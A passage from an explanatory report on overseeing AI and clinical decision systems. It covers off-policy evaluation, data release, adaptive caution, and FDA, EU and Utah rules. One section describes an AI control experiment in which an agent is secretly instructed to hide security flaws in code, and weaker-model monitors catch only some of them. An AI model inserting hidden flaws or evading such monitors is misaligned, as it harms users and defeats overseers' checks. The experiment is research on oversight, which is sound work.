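| Whichever of those three had the best past outcomes | 85.3 | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning | 89.3 | 1.7 |
| A random treatment | 97.9 | 1.6 |

The estimate that almost every patient would survive if treatments were chosen at random is based on the equivalent of fewer than two patients. An overseer who saw only the middle column would pick this policy because it appears to be the best, even though it has the least support of any on the list.

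The contrast was sharper for rheumatoid arthritis, where patients often stay on one treatment for months. The readable policy had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for the reinforcement learning policies.

This support limits how much a policy can improve on current practice. A value of 74.1 corresponds to about 87.0% survival, and the doctors' 71.6 to about 85.8%, a gain of a little over one percentage point. The gain could easily be zero, because the middle half of the value estimates across 50 random splits of the data ranged from 66.8 to 82.9. A large effective sample size also does not protect against hidden confounding.

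Better record-keeping can help with confounding. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which details a dataset must keep. As in importance sampling, a patient's weight for an action is the new policy's probability of taking it divided by the doctors' probability, both given the patient's full history. Two patients with different histories can share one simplified record only if their weights are equal for every action the new policy might take. If patients with unequal weights share a record, even unlimited data may not reveal the policy's value.

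Suppose nurses note which patients look close to death, and doctors give the drug to 90% of those patients and 10% of the others. The proposed rule withholds it from everyone. An untreated patient who looked close to death then has a weight of 10 (1/0.1), and any other untreated patient has a weight of about 1.1 (1/0.9). If the hospital deletes the nurses' note before sharing its data, analysts cannot tell the two groups apart and must again guess between world A and world B. If it keeps the note, and nothing else is hidden, they can estimate the number of deaths under the proposed rule.

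In tests on data from a video recommendation service, splitting each record into at most 64 well-chosen categories cut the remaining uncertainty about which policy was better by a median of 93%. This requires knowing which policies the data will be used to compare. A hospital that expects to evaluate dosing rules could record why doctors chose each dose. Where doctors consider two doses equally good, it could also choose between them at random and record that it did so.

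### Adjusting an agent's caution as results arrive

Some AI agents make thousands of decisions whose results people learn soon afterwards. An overseer can then start cautiously and adjust. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give a method with a mathematical guarantee. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. Weaker AI models score every action, and the system picks the one with the highest value of:

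U − λ × Δ

U is the agent's own rating of the action. Δ measures how far the overseers' scores for it differ from their scores for the fallback, added up over all the overseers. The number λ sets the level of caution. After each action, people observe the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it was not, and update λ:

new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

Here α is the harm rate people are willing to accept, and η controls the size of each adjustment. With α at 5% and η at 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. So 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful action, which keeps the long-run harm rate near one in twenty. The guarantee holds whatever order the tasks come in, even if an adversary chooses them.

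Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. An agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model.

| Setting | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Accept 5% harm | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Accept 20% harm | 17.0% | 17.7% |
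| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept harm close to or below the chosen rate, but most of the agent's extra ability went unused. It also needs two things that unverifiable decisions often lack: a harmless fallback and knowledge of whether each action did harm. A septic patient has no harmless fallback, since withholding treatment can kill. In the test, the researchers knew which actions did harm because they had arranged for the flaws.

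Late results weaken the guarantee. If each result arrives up to D decisions late, the limit on average harm after t decisions rises by D/(t + 1). A delay of 1,000 decisions adds about ten percentage points to the limit after 10,000 decisions. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The controller becomes more conservative only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first failure is catastrophic.

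### When a decision is irreversible or happens once

An overseer can sometimes replace an irreversible decision with a smaller or reversible one. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse between releases. A company today can first offer a model through its own servers, where it can withdraw access, and decide later whether to publish the weights. The evidence from this stage is useful but incomplete, because people can modify a published model in ways they can't through the company's servers.

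Waiting is another option if evidence is on its way. Suppose a hospital could never reverse a rule to withhold a drug, and the rule is equally likely to save 100 lives or cause 150 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Adopting it now would cause an average of 25 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Suppose instead that the hospital waits for a trial to show which case is true, and the delay loses a quarter of the possible benefit. It then saves 75 lives if the rule works and rejects the rule if it doesn't, for an average of 37.5 lives saved. Without a trial or other evidence, waiting is no better than rejecting the rule.

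Overseers can test parts of a decision such as whether to evacuate people from a volcano. They can check the instruments, study how often similar warning signs came before eruptions elsewhere, and time a practice evacuation. They can also check a forecaster's record on events that happen often, although skill at predicting small tremors may not carry over to a major eruption. They still have to decide which mistake would be worse, an unnecessary evacuation or a failure to evacuate before an eruption.

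### What the FDA asks for

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it before sale. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. It must also meet other conditions, such as not analysing medical images.

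When the FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, it kept this test but relaxed its position on software that offers a single recommendation. It had previously expected exempt software to present several options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The agency reasons that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can apply independent judgement. It worries about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. It treats urgent decisions differently because clinicians may not have time to review the recommendation. A sepsis dosing system would therefore probably count as a device, while a readable rule for choosing between two long-term blood pressure drugs might not.

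To qualify for the exemption, software must let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, but it doesn't need a measured benefit to patients. The guidance also recommends describing the data behind the software and the results of any validation studies, which would help a clinician who knows what to look for. But the experiments with apartment prices and biased X-ray models give little reason to assume that people who can see how a model works will catch its mistakes. For software that counts as a device, the FDA wants evidence of safety and effectiveness. Many manufacturers provide this by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new clinical trial.

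### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring or school admissions. Four of its articles bear on the choice between reasons and results:

| Article | What it requires | Readable decisions or measured outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Users must be able to interpret the system's output, and instructions must state its accuracy and known risks | Mainly readable output, with some performance figures |
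| 14 | People must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it | Readable output |
| 86 | People seriously affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main reasons | Readable decisions |
| 72 | Developers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Measured performance |

The EU AI Act requires transparency and explanation as well as monitoring, but for different purposes. Its preamble presents transparency as a remedy for opaque systems and explanation as a way to help people exercise their rights. Monitoring is meant to help developers learn from experience and correct problems quickly, including in systems that keep learning after release.

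None of the four articles requires a comparison with what would have happened under a different decision. A bank could report accurately how many of its borrowers defaulted and still not know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has also postponed the Act's high-risk obligations, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and the later one covers AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 86 are in a different part of the Act from the design duties, but they also apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

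Gardhouse and colleagues think the rules fit AI agents poorly. The Act is designed for systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release and that a person can oversee, but companies build agents to adapt and work largely alone. Many agents may not count as high-risk.

### What Utah asks for

Utah is testing a more gradual approach. In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported on a state-approved pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

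Utah already allowed an AI from another company, Doctronic, to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Politico reported in January 2026 that Doctronic had compared its system with doctors in 500 urgent care cases and found that its treatment plans matched theirs 99.2% of the time. The state hopes such pilots will make care easier to get, and it wants evidence from real use before it settles on permanent rules. It has said it will look at safety and patients' experience as well as the decisions.

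How much freedom the acne system gets depends on reviews of its prescriptions. These reviews, like Doctronic's comparison, measure agreement with physicians. A physician can spot a dangerous prescription before it harms a patient, but if physicians tend to choose a less effective cream, a system that does the same will pass.

Physicians can also miss rare errors if they review too few decisions. If they find no serious errors in 500 decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If one decision in 1,000 contained a serious error, physicians reviewing 500 decisions would find none about 61% of the time.

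That schedule may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes do little damage and a patient can stop using the cream. Patients can also see within a few months whether their skin has improved, although not whether a different cream would have worked better. The schedule would be much harder to defend for a drug whose harm is severe or takes years to appear.
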